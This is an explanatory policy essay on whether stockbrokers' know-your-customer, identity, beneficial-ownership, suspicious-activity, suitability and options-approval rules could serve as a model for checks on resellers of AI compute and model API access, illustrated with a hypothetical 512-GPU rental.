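# Stockbrokers' know-your-customer duties as a model for resellers of AI compute and model access

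## What brokers and AI resellers do

A know-your-customer duty requires a firm to find out who its customers are and to keep that information current for as long as it deals with them. Every stockbroker in the United States has such a duty. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed something similar for companies that rent out the computer chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). AI, like shares, is often sold through a middleman, who may be the only party that has dealt directly with the buyer.

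### Brokers and their three duties

A broker buys and sells securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) on behalf of customers. A dealer buys and sells them for itself, as a regular business. Many firms do both, so the legal term is "broker-dealer", and "broker" here covers both. The SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008) lists signs that a firm may need to register as a broker: it helps to negotiate or execute deals, its pay depends on their size or outcome, or it handles other people's money or securities. A company that sells only its own shares is generally neither a broker nor a dealer.

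The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency in charge of the securities markets. Before opening for business, most brokers must register with it and join a self-regulatory organisation, which for most of them is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The *2026 Industry Snapshot* (FINRA, 2026) describes FINRA as a private, non-profit membership body supervised by the SEC. FINRA writes rules of conduct for its members and examines their staff. At the end of 2025 it had 3,184 member firms with 639,723 registered representatives (FINRA, 2026). Firms that resell computing power or access to AI models have no equivalent of FINRA.

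The know-your-customer (KYC) duty covers every account. FINRA's current rule, *2090. Know Your Customer*, requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to learn and keep the essential facts about each customer and about the authority of anyone who acts for that customer. FINRA explained when it introduced the rule that the duty starts when the customer relationship begins and applies even if the broker never recommends anything.

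The suitability duty arises only when the broker recommends a trade or a strategy. The broker must then have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation suits the customer, given factors such as age, finances, aims and risk tolerance. Since June 2020, a stricter SEC standard, Regulation Best Interest, has governed recommendations to people who invest for themselves and their households. The suitability rule still applies to recommendations to other customers, such as pension funds, according to a FINRA notice on the change.

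The identity check comes from anti-money-laundering law and is much narrower. Before opening an account, the broker must collect the customer's name, address, identifying number and, for an individual, date of birth, and must then verify the customer's identity. The list for brokers is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The list for banks has nearly identical wording and is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the same code.

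When a widow opens an account for a family trust and lets her son place the orders, the broker's identity check collects the trust's name, address and taxpayer number. The know-your-customer duty also requires the broker to find out whether the son may trade for the trust, and within what limits. The suitability duty applies only when the broker recommends an investment, such as a risky bond.

### How computing power reaches a customer

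Developers train AI models and run them for users on large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute". Few users of compute own the chips they need, so most rent them.

The chain starts with a chip owner. CoreWeave, an American company, has bought many Nvidia GPUs and rented them to other technology firms, including Microsoft. The next link is a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, which sells computing over the internet to the public. A GPU reseller rents out capacity that it has rented or bought, or arranges such rentals between others. Vast.ai, for instance, runs a marketplace where owners of GPUs rent them to strangers by the hour. The last link is the customer, who may be a student, a start-up or the subsidiary of a company in another country.

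The distinction between brokers and dealers fits this trade fairly well. A marketplace that brings owner and renter together for a fee acts like a broker. A firm that rents a thousand GPUs wholesale and sublets them in smaller lots is closer to a dealer, since it trades on its own account. In either case, the upstream provider, whose capacity is being resold, may never learn who the final customer is.

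The customer usually gets remote control of a machine and can install any software on it. The reseller knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it does not ordinarily look at the code or the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers could still use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to establish how much compute a job has consumed and whether it is large-scale training or the running of a finished model.

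### How AI models reach a customer

Access to a finished model is a different product from compute. The developer usually keeps the model on its own or a partner's computers and sells access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way.

Developers also sell through authorised cloud channels, where a large cloud company's customers can use a developer's model under the cloud company's own account system. Google's Vertex AI, for example, offers Claude. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer one account and one interface for models from many developers. OpenRouter discloses where it sends each customer's requests. Application builders put models inside their own products. Harvey, for example, sells law firms an assistant that runs on models from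 OpenAI and other developers, and the lawyers who use it don't need an account with any of those developers.

A relay service also sells access to other companies' models, but without the developer's permission and without disclosing its source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services, which it calls "shadow APIs". They typically sell access on credentials they hold and take payment through a personal account. They appeal to customers in China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI does not offer its API directly, and to students and small laboratories, for whom official prices are high.

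Aggregators and relay services are both API resellers, firms that sell access to another company's model, and a single request may pass through several of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network, since the same firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in the next. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map is least reliable for small resellers, because its coverage is densest around the large model developers and public documents leave out private deals.

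The firm that runs a model can see far more than a GPU reseller can, because it receives every request as readable text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, although approved customers can have their content left out. Google's standard period on Vertex AI is 90 days. The large platforms also tie requests to an authenticated account, but the survey distinguishes this from full KYC, since an account is only a login and a means of payment. An application builder's account may serve thousands of people, and a relay service's account may serve anyone. This resembles a stockbroker's omnibus account, in which an intermediary pools the business of many customers whom the upstream firm does not know.

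### What a customer check should prevent

US export rules require a licence to ship the most capable chips to China, but a Chinese company can instead rent access to them in a data centre in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping buyers from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going into a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of chip power, roughly operations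 per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common data-centre model. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries, so the seller has to know who owns the customer.

Large training runs can go ahead without any government knowing. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, since a provider that knew its largest customers could warn of sudden advances in what AI can do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula for the compute used: the chip's peak speed × the share of that speed in use × the seconds of use × the number of chips. A customer who rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed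 of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days uses about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A customer can divide its business among resellers. A US export rule of January 2025, summarised in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, set controls on closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Thirty-three contracts like the one above, each with a different reseller, would pass that figure, but each reseller would see only about 3 per cent of the total. Training one model across so many sites is slow and awkward, which gives some protection. *Near-Term Verification Methods* nevertheless concludes that providers would probably have to share information for such counts to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others or move it to another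 country.

Misuse of a finished model is harder to detect from the amount of use. Someone who wants help breaking into a network or making a weapon may need only a few conversations, too few for a reseller to notice from the bill. The US government cited cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for its January 2025 rule, most of which it withdrew in November 2026. The evidence of this kind of misuse is in the content of the requests. Knowing the customer's name helps mainly afterwards, when somebody has to cut off the account or find the person.

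The last harm falls on the developers. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities that it did not pay to develop. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is modest for a single customer, so only someone who can connect the accounts can see the pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also alleged the three companies had routed their traffic through proxy services that resell access to Western models.

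### The bank's check and the broker's duties

Most proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on compute have started from the identity check that banks use. Egan and Heim describe KYC as a standard that the banking sector developed to identify and verify its clients. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces it to the effort against money laundering and terrorist financing, and *Beyond Training* takes its financial model from the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for that effort. Some proposals go further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also covers the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer), the customer's key personnel and the purpose of the work, as reported by the customer. *Toward a Global Regime* would have providers collect documents on the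 customer's intended AI projects and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified.

A broker must do more than check a customer's identity. It must keep its knowledge of the customer current for as long as the account is open, and know who may act for the customer. When it recommends a product, it must also judge whether that product suits that customer. This suitability duty is meant to protect the investor from bad advice, but a company that rents 5,000 GPUs seldom needs protection from its supplier. The people at risk are third parties. A suitability duty for AI resellers would therefore have to be about whether the product is safe in this customer's hands, and the reseller could hardly judge that without knowing something about what the customer plans to do.

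A broker usually knows both who its customer is and what the customer buys and sells, because it keeps the customer's file and handles the orders. In the AI trade, different firms often hold these two kinds of knowledge. A GPU reseller may have full company records for a customer whose programs it never sees, while a model developer whose model is reached through a relay service may be able to read every request without knowing who wrote it. This raises the question of what a know-your-customer duty can achieve when the seller knows only the buyer or only the use.

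## What the broker rules say and which clauses carry over

A broker's duties come from several rules. Some apply as soon as a customer opens an account, some only when the broker gives advice, and a few before the customer may buy a particular kind of product. Following one request through all of them is the easiest way to see which would help a seller of compute or model access.

A company registered in Delaware eight months ago asks a GPU reseller to rent it 512 H100-class chips for three months. It has eleven employees, and the reseller has never dealt with it. The founders say they want to train a model that reads medical scans. Two founders own 30 per cent each, and an investment fund in Singapore owns the other 40 per cent. The reseller's chips are in a data centre in Malaysia. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $2.2 million. At 40 per cent of peak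 speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The company also wants an account with an API reseller so that its engineers can use a leading model to write code.

| Clause | Purpose for a broker | Counterpart for an AI reseller |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2090 (know your customer) | Learn the facts needed to run the account properly and lawfully | Company facts, authorised users, and whatever facts other law makes relevant |
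| Identity check | Confirm that the customer is who it claims to be | Nearly the same check, completed before access starts |
| Beneficial-owner rule | Find the people behind a company | The same, plus the headquarters of the ultimate parent company |
| Suspicious-activity rule | Report possible crime to the government | Reports of split orders, or of use that does not fit the declared purpose |
| FINRA Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest | Protect the customer from bad advice | No direct counterpart |
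| FINRA Rule 2360 (options) | Keep customers out of risky products that they cannot handle | Written approval before large clusters or sensitive model functions |
| European appropriateness test | Warn inexperienced customers who buy without advice | A check on unprompted requests, with power to refuse |
| European product governance | Keep a product among the customers it suits | The developer or cloud company defines permitted customers, and resellers report back |

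### The know-your-customer rule

FINRA Rule 2090 requires firms to know the "essential facts" about every customer. A note to the rule defines these as the facts a firm needs to service the account effectively, follow special handling instructions, understand the authority of each person who acts for the customer, or comply with the law.

The reseller would learn the facts it needs to service the account even without a rule, since it can't set up 512 chips without asking how the customer wants them connected and whom to call when a machine fails. Handling instructions are more awkward because following them can leave the reseller knowing less about the customer's work. A customer that works with hospital scans, for example, may well forbid the reseller's staff to log in to the machines, and the reseller would have to record and follow that instruction.

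The clause on authority suits a GPU reseller, which can ask who may place orders and who will administer the machines, and confirm the names with a director of the customer's company. An API reseller would find this harder. Customers usually reach a model with an API key, a long password that their software sends with every request, and anyone with a copy of the key can use it. The reseller can find out who is responsible for the key, but it can't easily tell who is using it on a given day.

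The last purpose, compliance with the law, matters most for AI, and what it requires depends entirely on other rules. For example, the 512 chips amount to about 8 million TPP, two-thirds of the November 2026 export rule's licence threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The reseller's suppliers will therefore want to know where the customer's ultimate parent company is based, so the reseller has to ask. Rule 2090 itself would not make the reseller ask what the model is for. A copy of the rule for AI resellers would need another law to specify which uses matter.

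An earlier version of the rule, the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 405, was broader. It required brokers to learn the essential facts about every customer and about "every order", and an official interpretation directed staff to make every effort to verify the validity of each order. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2010) explains why FINRA dropped the words about orders: many specific rules already governed how brokers handle orders, and the suitability rule already required them to understand what they recommend. Sellers of compute have no such body of order-handling rules, so the older wording would suit them better. The order is what stands out in the example, because a company with no record is asking for a great deal of computing power.

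Brokers must also keep their knowledge of customers current, but there is no fixed timetable. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-02*, a firm should verify the essential facts at intervals that would reasonably prevent and detect mishandling of the account after a change in the customer's circumstances. A separate SEC rule requires brokers to try to update certain records every 36 months for accounts on which they have made suitability judgements. A three-month compute rental would end long before then, so an AI version would have to require updates after certain events instead, such as a change of owner or a request for another 500 chips.

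### Identity checks

The identity check would carry over with few changes, since it hardly depends on what the firm sells. The reseller would collect the same details as a broker. Under the broker rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, it could verify them from documents such as certified articles of incorporation, or by comparing them with a public database, checking references with other financial institutions or obtaining a financial statement. The firm must be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It must also compare the customer's name with government lists of known or suspected terrorists.

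The company in the example would pass, because it exists and has genuine papers. So would a shell company that someone had set up properly to hide the real user.

Brokers may complete the verification within a reasonable time after the account opens. They must have a procedure for failed verification that covers when to refuse the account, what the customer may do while verification is under way, when to close the account and when to report it. A broker can freeze an account with the money still in it, but an AI reseller can't take back computing that a customer has already done. If the check took two weeks, the company could use about 15 per cent of its three months before the check ended. An AI reseller should therefore finish the check before it turns the machines on.

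Regulators have recently relaxed parts of this check. In June 2025, US banking agencies allowed banks to obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer. The same option would help a reseller that signs up customers online, provided the third party's data are reliable.

A further clause allows a broker to rely on another financial institution's check of a shared customer. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have its own anti-money-laundering programme under a federal regulator and certify every year, under a contract, that it is doing the checks. A cloud company that rents chips to a reseller would want this arrangement, because the reseller deals with the customer. But an ordinary GPU reseller has no legal duty to run such a programme and no such regulator, so the cloud company would have only the reseller's word that the checks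 were done. The clause could work for AI only once someone supervises resellers.

### Beneficial owners

Since 2018, brokers and banks have also had to identify the people behind most companies that open accounts. The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines these beneficial owners as each individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The broker or bank therefore has to identify between one and five people for each company.

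The two founders in the example each own 30 per cent, so the reseller would collect their names, addresses, dates of birth and identification numbers. One of them could also serve as the person in control. The Singapore fund owns 40 per cent. An investor with 60 per cent of the fund would indirectly own 24 per cent of the company (0.60 × 0.40) and fall just outside the test. An investor with 65 per cent of the fund would indirectly own 26 per cent, and the company would have to name that investor. If a US-registered investment adviser ran the fund, the company would not have to name anyone behind it.

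The reseller would not have to check the ownership structure. Guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, allows a firm to rely on what the customer's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) adds that the company must name its real owners and may not put forward nominees or "straw men". The firm has to verify that the people named are real, for which a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough, but it does not have to verify that they own the company. A federal register might have partly filled this gap, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

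The test has another weakness for AI, because export controls depend on which company ultimately owns the customer, while the beneficial-owner rule requires only the names of individuals. Suppose that a listed company in Beijing with thousands of small shareholders owned all of the Delaware company. No individual would own 25 per cent, so the form would list only the person in control, who might be an American living in California. The reseller could comply fully with the rule and never learn of the parent company. It would have to ask separately for the ultimate parent and its headquarters.

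FinCEN previously required firms to check a company's owners at every new account. Under an order of February 2026, firms may check them when the company opens its first account, and again only when facts raise doubt or the firm's own risk procedures call for it. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this change permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change because collecting the same information repeatedly is a nuisance to customers and has little value. The proposal would also confirm that firms may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

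A lighter rule on repeat accounts would suit resellers, whose customers may open a new project every week. But it relies on the reseller noticing when something has changed. If a customer's founders sold their shares in the second month, the reseller would probably not know unless the contract required them to disclose the sale.

### Suspicious activity

Brokers' anti-money-laundering programmes must include procedures for understanding the nature and purpose of each customer relationship. The firm uses this information to build a risk profile and look for activity that does not fit. This requirement is closer to a question about end use than anything in the identity check. The reseller in the example would record "training a medical imaging model, 512 chips, three months" and compare later activity with it.

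The eCFR's *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* requires a broker to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if the broker knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it uses the broker for a crime, is meant to hide illegal funds, or is designed to evade the reporting rules, for example by splitting a large sum into small ones. The broker must also report a transaction of that size that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if the broker has examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

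Much of this would work for a GPU reseller. Splitting a large order among several accounts to stay below a limit is much like splitting a cash deposit, and a reseller can detect it when the accounts share a payment card or a founder. Activity that is out of character for a customer is harder to judge. The reseller could see the mismatch if the medical company asked for 4,000 chips in its second month, but if the company trained a different kind of model on the same 512 chips, its bill would not change.

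The money threshold is a bad fit for API resellers. The GPU contract in the example is worth more than 400 times the threshold, but asking a model for help with a weapon might cost less than a dollar. A reporting duty for model access would have to depend on the content of requests, or on signs such as many accounts with one owner.

The filing deadline would also need to change. A broker has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts, which is a third of the rental in the example, and up to 60 days if it has no suspect. But it must telephone the authorities at once in urgent cases such as terrorist financing.

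Other provisions would also be worth copying. A broker may not tell the customer that it has filed a report, and the law protects it from liability for filing one. Without that protection, a reseller that reported a customer's confidential project on a mistaken suspicion could face a lawsuit. Brokers involved in the same transaction may also share the underlying facts and file a joint report. A similar provision would let two resellers share information about a customer who had approached both. They would still need an agency able to judge the report, since FinCEN's expertise is financial.

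In April, FinCEN proposed rewriting the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes as a whole, which it said would let firms concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). An AI reseller could follow the same principle, because checking every student who rents one chip for an afternoon as thoroughly as a company that wants 512 chips would use up money and staff and find very little.

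### Suitability and Regulation Best Interest

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* sets out a three-part duty that applies when a broker makes a recommendation. "Reasonable-basis" suitability requires the broker to understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. "Customer-specific" suitability requires a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the particular customer. "Quantitative" suitability covers a series of recommended trades that may each be sensible but are excessive together. Brokers who earn commission on every trade have an incentive to recommend too many.

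FINRA has never given "recommendation" a fixed definition. It asks whether a customer would reasonably take the message as a suggestion to act or refrain from acting. The more closely the firm tailors the message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. FINRA says it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program started the communication.

Regulation Best Interest, the stricter standard for household investors, requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation and not to put its own interest first. The broker must disclose the important facts about the relationship and its conflicts of interest, take care over the recommendation, manage the conflicts, and maintain policies to comply with the regulation. The regulation still applies only to recommendations. The company in the example is not a household, so Rule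 2111 would apply instead if it were buying securities.

If a company writes to a reseller and asks for 512 chips, the reseller has made no recommendation, and neither rule would require it to do anything. If the reseller's salesman replied that 1,024 chips would finish the job sooner, the suitability rule would apply, and the reseller would have to consider whether the company needed 1,024 chips and could pay for them. It would ask for a budget, which it could check against bank statements, and a technical plan, which it could check against ordinary engineering practice. These steps protect the company from overspending.

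The suitability duty protects only the customer. If the founders secretly wanted the cluster to develop malicious software, 512 chips might suit their needs, and the salesman's advice would pass the test. Customers in ordinary suitability cases have good reason to give the broker true information because bad advice would harm them, but a customer who intends to harm other people has good reason to lie.

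Copying the institutional exemption would make matters worse. A broker need not consider whether a recommendation suits an institution if it reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks and the institution states that it is using its own judgement. An institution here means a bank, an insurer, a registered fund or adviser, or any other customer with at least $50 million in assets. The exemption makes sense for investments, because an expert buyer needs less protection. In AI, however, an expert buyer with a large budget is the customer most able to train a dangerous model, so the exemption would relax the check where it matters most.

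Two of the duties are still worth keeping. The reasonable-basis duty requires sellers to understand their product, and an API reseller could reasonably be required to know which of its models can help with cyberattacks and what safeguards the developer has applied. The quantitative suitability duty addresses a problem similar to that of a customer accumulating compute over many contracts. Since 2020 it has no longer been limited to brokers who control the customer's account, but it still counts only trades that the broker recommended. A rule for compute would have to count everything the customer bought.

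Recommendations may also be more common in AI sales than the example suggests. Some API resellers use software to choose a model for each request. Under FINRA's test, a program that told a particular customer which model to use might well be making a recommendation. Rule 2111 also forbids firms from disclaiming the duty. A duty like suitability could protect these sellers' customers from poor or overpriced models, but it would do little about misuse.

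### Approval before the first order

Options rules are a better model, because the broker has to make a judgement even when the customer asks for the product unprompted. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a security at a fixed price within a set period. The seller, called the writer, must honour that right if the buyer uses it. Someone who writes a call option without owning the shares, known as an "uncovered" call, can lose far more than the price received for it.

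Under FINRA's Rule 2360, a broker may not accept an options order until a qualified supervisor has approved the customer's account in writing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* confirms that this applies to customers who make their own decisions as well as to those who take advice. The firm must try to learn the customer's income, net worth, employment, and investment aims and experience, among other things. If the customer refuses to answer, the firm must record the refusal and take it into account.

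A firm can approve a customer for only some types of options trading. It may let one customer buy options, let another write them against shares they own, and let only a few write uncovered options. For uncovered writing, it must set specific criteria and a minimum equity requirement, and give the customer a special statement of the risks. A named supervisor must approve any exception and record the reasons. The firm must then keep records that let it review the size and frequency of each customer's trades and whether they match the types it approved. Penny stocks, futures and day trading also require explicit approval, according to the SEC's 2010 notice.

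The tiered structure would transfer quite easily. A GPU reseller could let anyone rent a few chips after a simple identity check, require a written plan for a few hundred, and send requests for several thousand to a senior employee. An API reseller could give ordinary customers the standard model and require approval for a version with fewer restrictions on security research. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, as are the ones brokers choose for options.

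For the 512 chips, the reseller would ask what the model is for, how large it will be, where the training data come from, who will run the job, whether the company will let others use the machines and who is paying. It could verify a fair amount of this:

- The founders' work history, from publications and former employers.
- The source of the money, from bank records. An eight-month-old company that can pay $2.2 million has a backer, and the payment may reveal more about that backer than the ownership form does.
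- The hospital that supplies the scans, by telephoning it.
- The number of chips in use and the hours, from the reseller's own meters.

The approval might then cover up to 512 chips for 90 days, for medical imaging, with no subletting. The reseller could enforce the chip and time limits automatically, but it would have much more trouble enforcing the limit on use and the ban on subletting. A customer with a real hospital contract could still use the chips for something else at night.

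FINRA's options rule depends on customers being honest, because they verify their own information. The broker sends the information back to the customer within 15 days of approval and invites corrections, and if the customer does not reply, the information counts as verified. This catches a salesman who has exaggerated a client's wealth, if the client objects, but not a customer who has lied, so a compute rule would need evidence from someone other than the customer.

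The purpose also differs. FINRA says in the 2021 notice that it regards the approval standard as comparable to suitability. The supervisor considers whether the customer can understand and bear the risk, while an AI reseller would have to consider whether other people should bear it. The SEC's 1978 special study of the options market, which led to much of the present system, found that firms were not collecting enough information to judge their customers. But options supervisors knew which facts to look for, because income and experience are reasonable guides to whether someone can afford a loss. No similar list of facts reliably separates a safe AI customer from a dangerous one.

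### The European appropriateness test

MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment markets, also covers customers who buy without advice. When a customer asks for a complex product, the firm must ask about their knowledge and experience with that type of product. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer. If the customer won't answer, the firm must warn that it can't make the assessment. In either case the directive allows the customer to go ahead. For simple products, such as ordinary listed shares bought at the customer's own initiative, the firm may skip the assessment.

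The distinction between simple and complex products could help AI resellers. A reseller could rent out one chip, or provide a widely available model through its standard interface, without asking the customer questions. The request for 512 chips would count as complex because of its size.

The test itself would be of little use. The reseller would ask whether the founders had run a large cluster before, and could check their careers. It would warn inexperienced founders that they might waste their money and let experienced ones proceed, although this experience makes a malicious customer more capable. A warning also has no effect on someone who knows the risk and intends others to bear it. An AI rule could borrow the trigger, but it would have to replace the warning with a power to refuse customers for reasons other than inexperience.

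### European product governance

Product governance starts earlier, with the company that makes the product. Under MiFID II and its supplementary Directive 2017/593, a firm that designs an investment product must define its target market, meaning the type of customer whose needs and characteristics the product fits, and identify groups for whom the product is unsuitable. The distributor must obtain this information, define its own target market and sell accordingly. It then gives the maker sales information to check whether the product is reaching the intended customers.

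The directive also says that when several firms distribute a product, the one with the direct customer relationship has ultimate responsibility for the distributor's duties. The firms in between must pass the maker's information down the chain and let the maker obtain sales information if it needs it. AI resale needs a similar rule, because the upstream provider often has no contact with the final customer.

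The fit is best for API resellers. A model developer knows more than any reseller about what its model can do, and could define permitted customers and uses when it released the model. It might allow general business use, require extra checks for customers working in biology, and exclude certain countries. The API reseller in the example would establish that the company wanted to write software, then report the sale as general business use. The developer could compare the report with the requests that reached its servers. If a customer reported under general business use kept asking how to synthesize toxins, the developer could ask the reseller for an explanation.

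The directive is less useful for GPU resellers because it is not obvious who the maker is. Nvidia makes the chip, the data centre turns it into a computing service, and the reseller may add its own software. The directive applies the maker's duties to intermediaries to the extent that those duties are relevant to the service they provide, so several firms in the chain could have to define a target market. That market would be very wide, since a GPU is useful to almost anyone with a large calculation to do. The definition would therefore matter mainly for the customers it excluded, and most of those exclusions would come from export law.

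In the example, the data centre might exclude any company whose parent company is in an arms-embargoed country and any customer that sublets to strangers. The reseller would then ask about the Singapore fund, check the company's corporate records and report a sale of 512 chips to a medical software company. Nobody in the chain could confirm from that report that the work was medical.

A seller that does not give advice may not know enough even to place a customer in the right group. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, accepts in its guidelines that such a firm can usually assess only a customer's type, knowledge and experience. It still expects firms to report sales to the excluded group. An AI reseller could readily report a sale to an excluded country, but to report an excluded use it would have to know what the customer was using the product for.

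Resellers would also object on commercial grounds, because a data centre or model developer that learned the names of a reseller's best customers could offer those customers a better price directly. For many purposes, sales totals by country and type of customer would be enough, without names. But totals would not help a developer connect 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or help a cloud company find a customer renting from ten resellers. For that, the firms would have to share customers' identities with each other or with a third party that did not compete with them.

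Finally, product governance depends on each firm in the chain dealing openly with the next. A distributor whose supplier is outside the European rules must still take reasonable steps to obtain adequate information about the product. The same duty makes sense for an API reseller that offers models from a developer abroad. A relay service, however, has no agreement with the developer, so it has no one to send a sales report to. The developer can only treat it as a customer and try to detect the reselling from its account and traffic.

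## Broker rules and cases where the end customer is hidden

A relay service hides its customers from the model developer on purpose, whereas most hidden customers in the securities business are hidden for ordinary reasons. For example, a foreign bank that buys American shares for 2,000 clients opens one omnibus account with a New York broker in its own name. It sends in combined orders and keeps its own record of which client owns what. The broker deals only with the bank, which usually prefers this arrangement because the broker might otherwise approach the bank's clients directly.

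The GPU trade works in much the same way. If the reseller in the example rents 4,000 chips from the Malaysian data centre under one contract, then sublets 512 to the medical imaging company and the rest to twenty other customers, the data centre has only one customer on its books, the reseller.

Securities regulators deal with hidden end customers in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the upstream firm must know about those customers and how much it must control what they do.

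### When the intermediary counts as the customer

Brokers must check the identity of each "customer", so the definition of that word determines how far down the chain they must look. In 2002 the Treasury and the SEC proposed a definition that included everyone with authority over an account. According to the SEC, that part of the definition drew the most comment. The final rule, issued in 2003, covers only the person who opens the account.

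Staff of the two agencies then explained what this meant for pooled accounts, in the SEC's *Question and Answer Regarding the Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2003). A broker may treat the intermediary as its only customer in these circumstances:

- The intermediary uses the account for trades that settle at another financial institution, or gives the broker limited information only so that it can deliver assets to a client's account elsewhere.
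- The broker uses that information mainly to help the intermediary keep records, or to set up short-lived sub-accounts for moving assets.
- The intermediary initiates every transaction.
- The clients have no direct control over the account or its sub-accounts.

The broker then verifies only the intermediary, even if it knows some of the clients' names. FinCEN later took the same approach to agents who lend shares on behalf of other owners. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Question* (2006), a broker that borrows the shares treats only the agent as its customer.

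For AI, the conditions on initiative and control matter most. A GPU reseller would nearly always fail them, because its customers log in to the machines and start their own jobs. The data centre would then have to identify those customers itself. An application builder that sells a legal assistant comes closer to meeting the conditions, because its own software composes the requests that reach the model. An aggregator that forwards its customers' requests unchanged would fail them.

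Even when a broker need not verify an intermediary's clients, it may still have to ask about them. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2020), which gives the staff's views and has no legal force, describes a typical fraud in low-priced shares. A group that secretly controls a tiny company moves its shares to nominee companies abroad, each holding less than 5 per cent, because a larger holding can trigger a duty to disclose. The nominees open accounts with foreign intermediaries, which trade through omnibus accounts at other foreign intermediaries. The last intermediary in the chain has an omnibus account at an American broker. The group then promotes the shares and sells them to the public, often spreading the trades over several brokers so that none can see the whole pattern. A customer might similarly spread a training run over several GPU resellers.

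The staff expect a broker to consider how many layers of intermediaries lie between it and the owner, and to find out what kinds of clients the intermediary has. When the risk is high, the broker may need to learn about individual clients. A foreign privacy law that prevents this does not excuse the broker, and in the staff's view it generally makes the account riskier. The broker can ask the intermediary to certify that it has verified its clients, ask for anonymised details about them, or monitor the trades more closely. If these steps are not enough, it should consider closing the account, rejecting the trades and reporting them. The bulletin also warns that a broker that carries out the trades may be liable for helping a fraud even if it has met its reporting duty.

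These schemes continue. FINRA reported in December 2025 that nominee accounts were coordinating sales of their shares to foreign omnibus accounts before the promoters drove up the price.

A data centre could do the same by accepting a pooled account for small rentals and requiring the end customers' names for any rental above a set number of chips. It would treat a reseller that supplies other resellers as a higher risk. A model developer could ask for the end customer's name when a request triggers its misuse filters, although it would already have received the request by then.

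### Relying on another firm's checks

The clause that lets a broker rely on another firm's identity check requires that firm to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Investment advisers did not have to run one, though they often know the client far better than the broker does. The SIA, the brokers' trade association at the time, asked the SEC for relief. Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* (2004) reported that SEC staff agreed not to act, in specific circumstances, against a broker that relied on an adviser, even if the adviser had no anti-money-laundering duties of its own.

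The relief was practical, and advisers do answer to the SEC in other respects. But the relief let a broker rely on checks that no anti-money-laundering rule required the adviser to make. Similar relief for GPU resellers, which no regulator supervises, would be weaker still.

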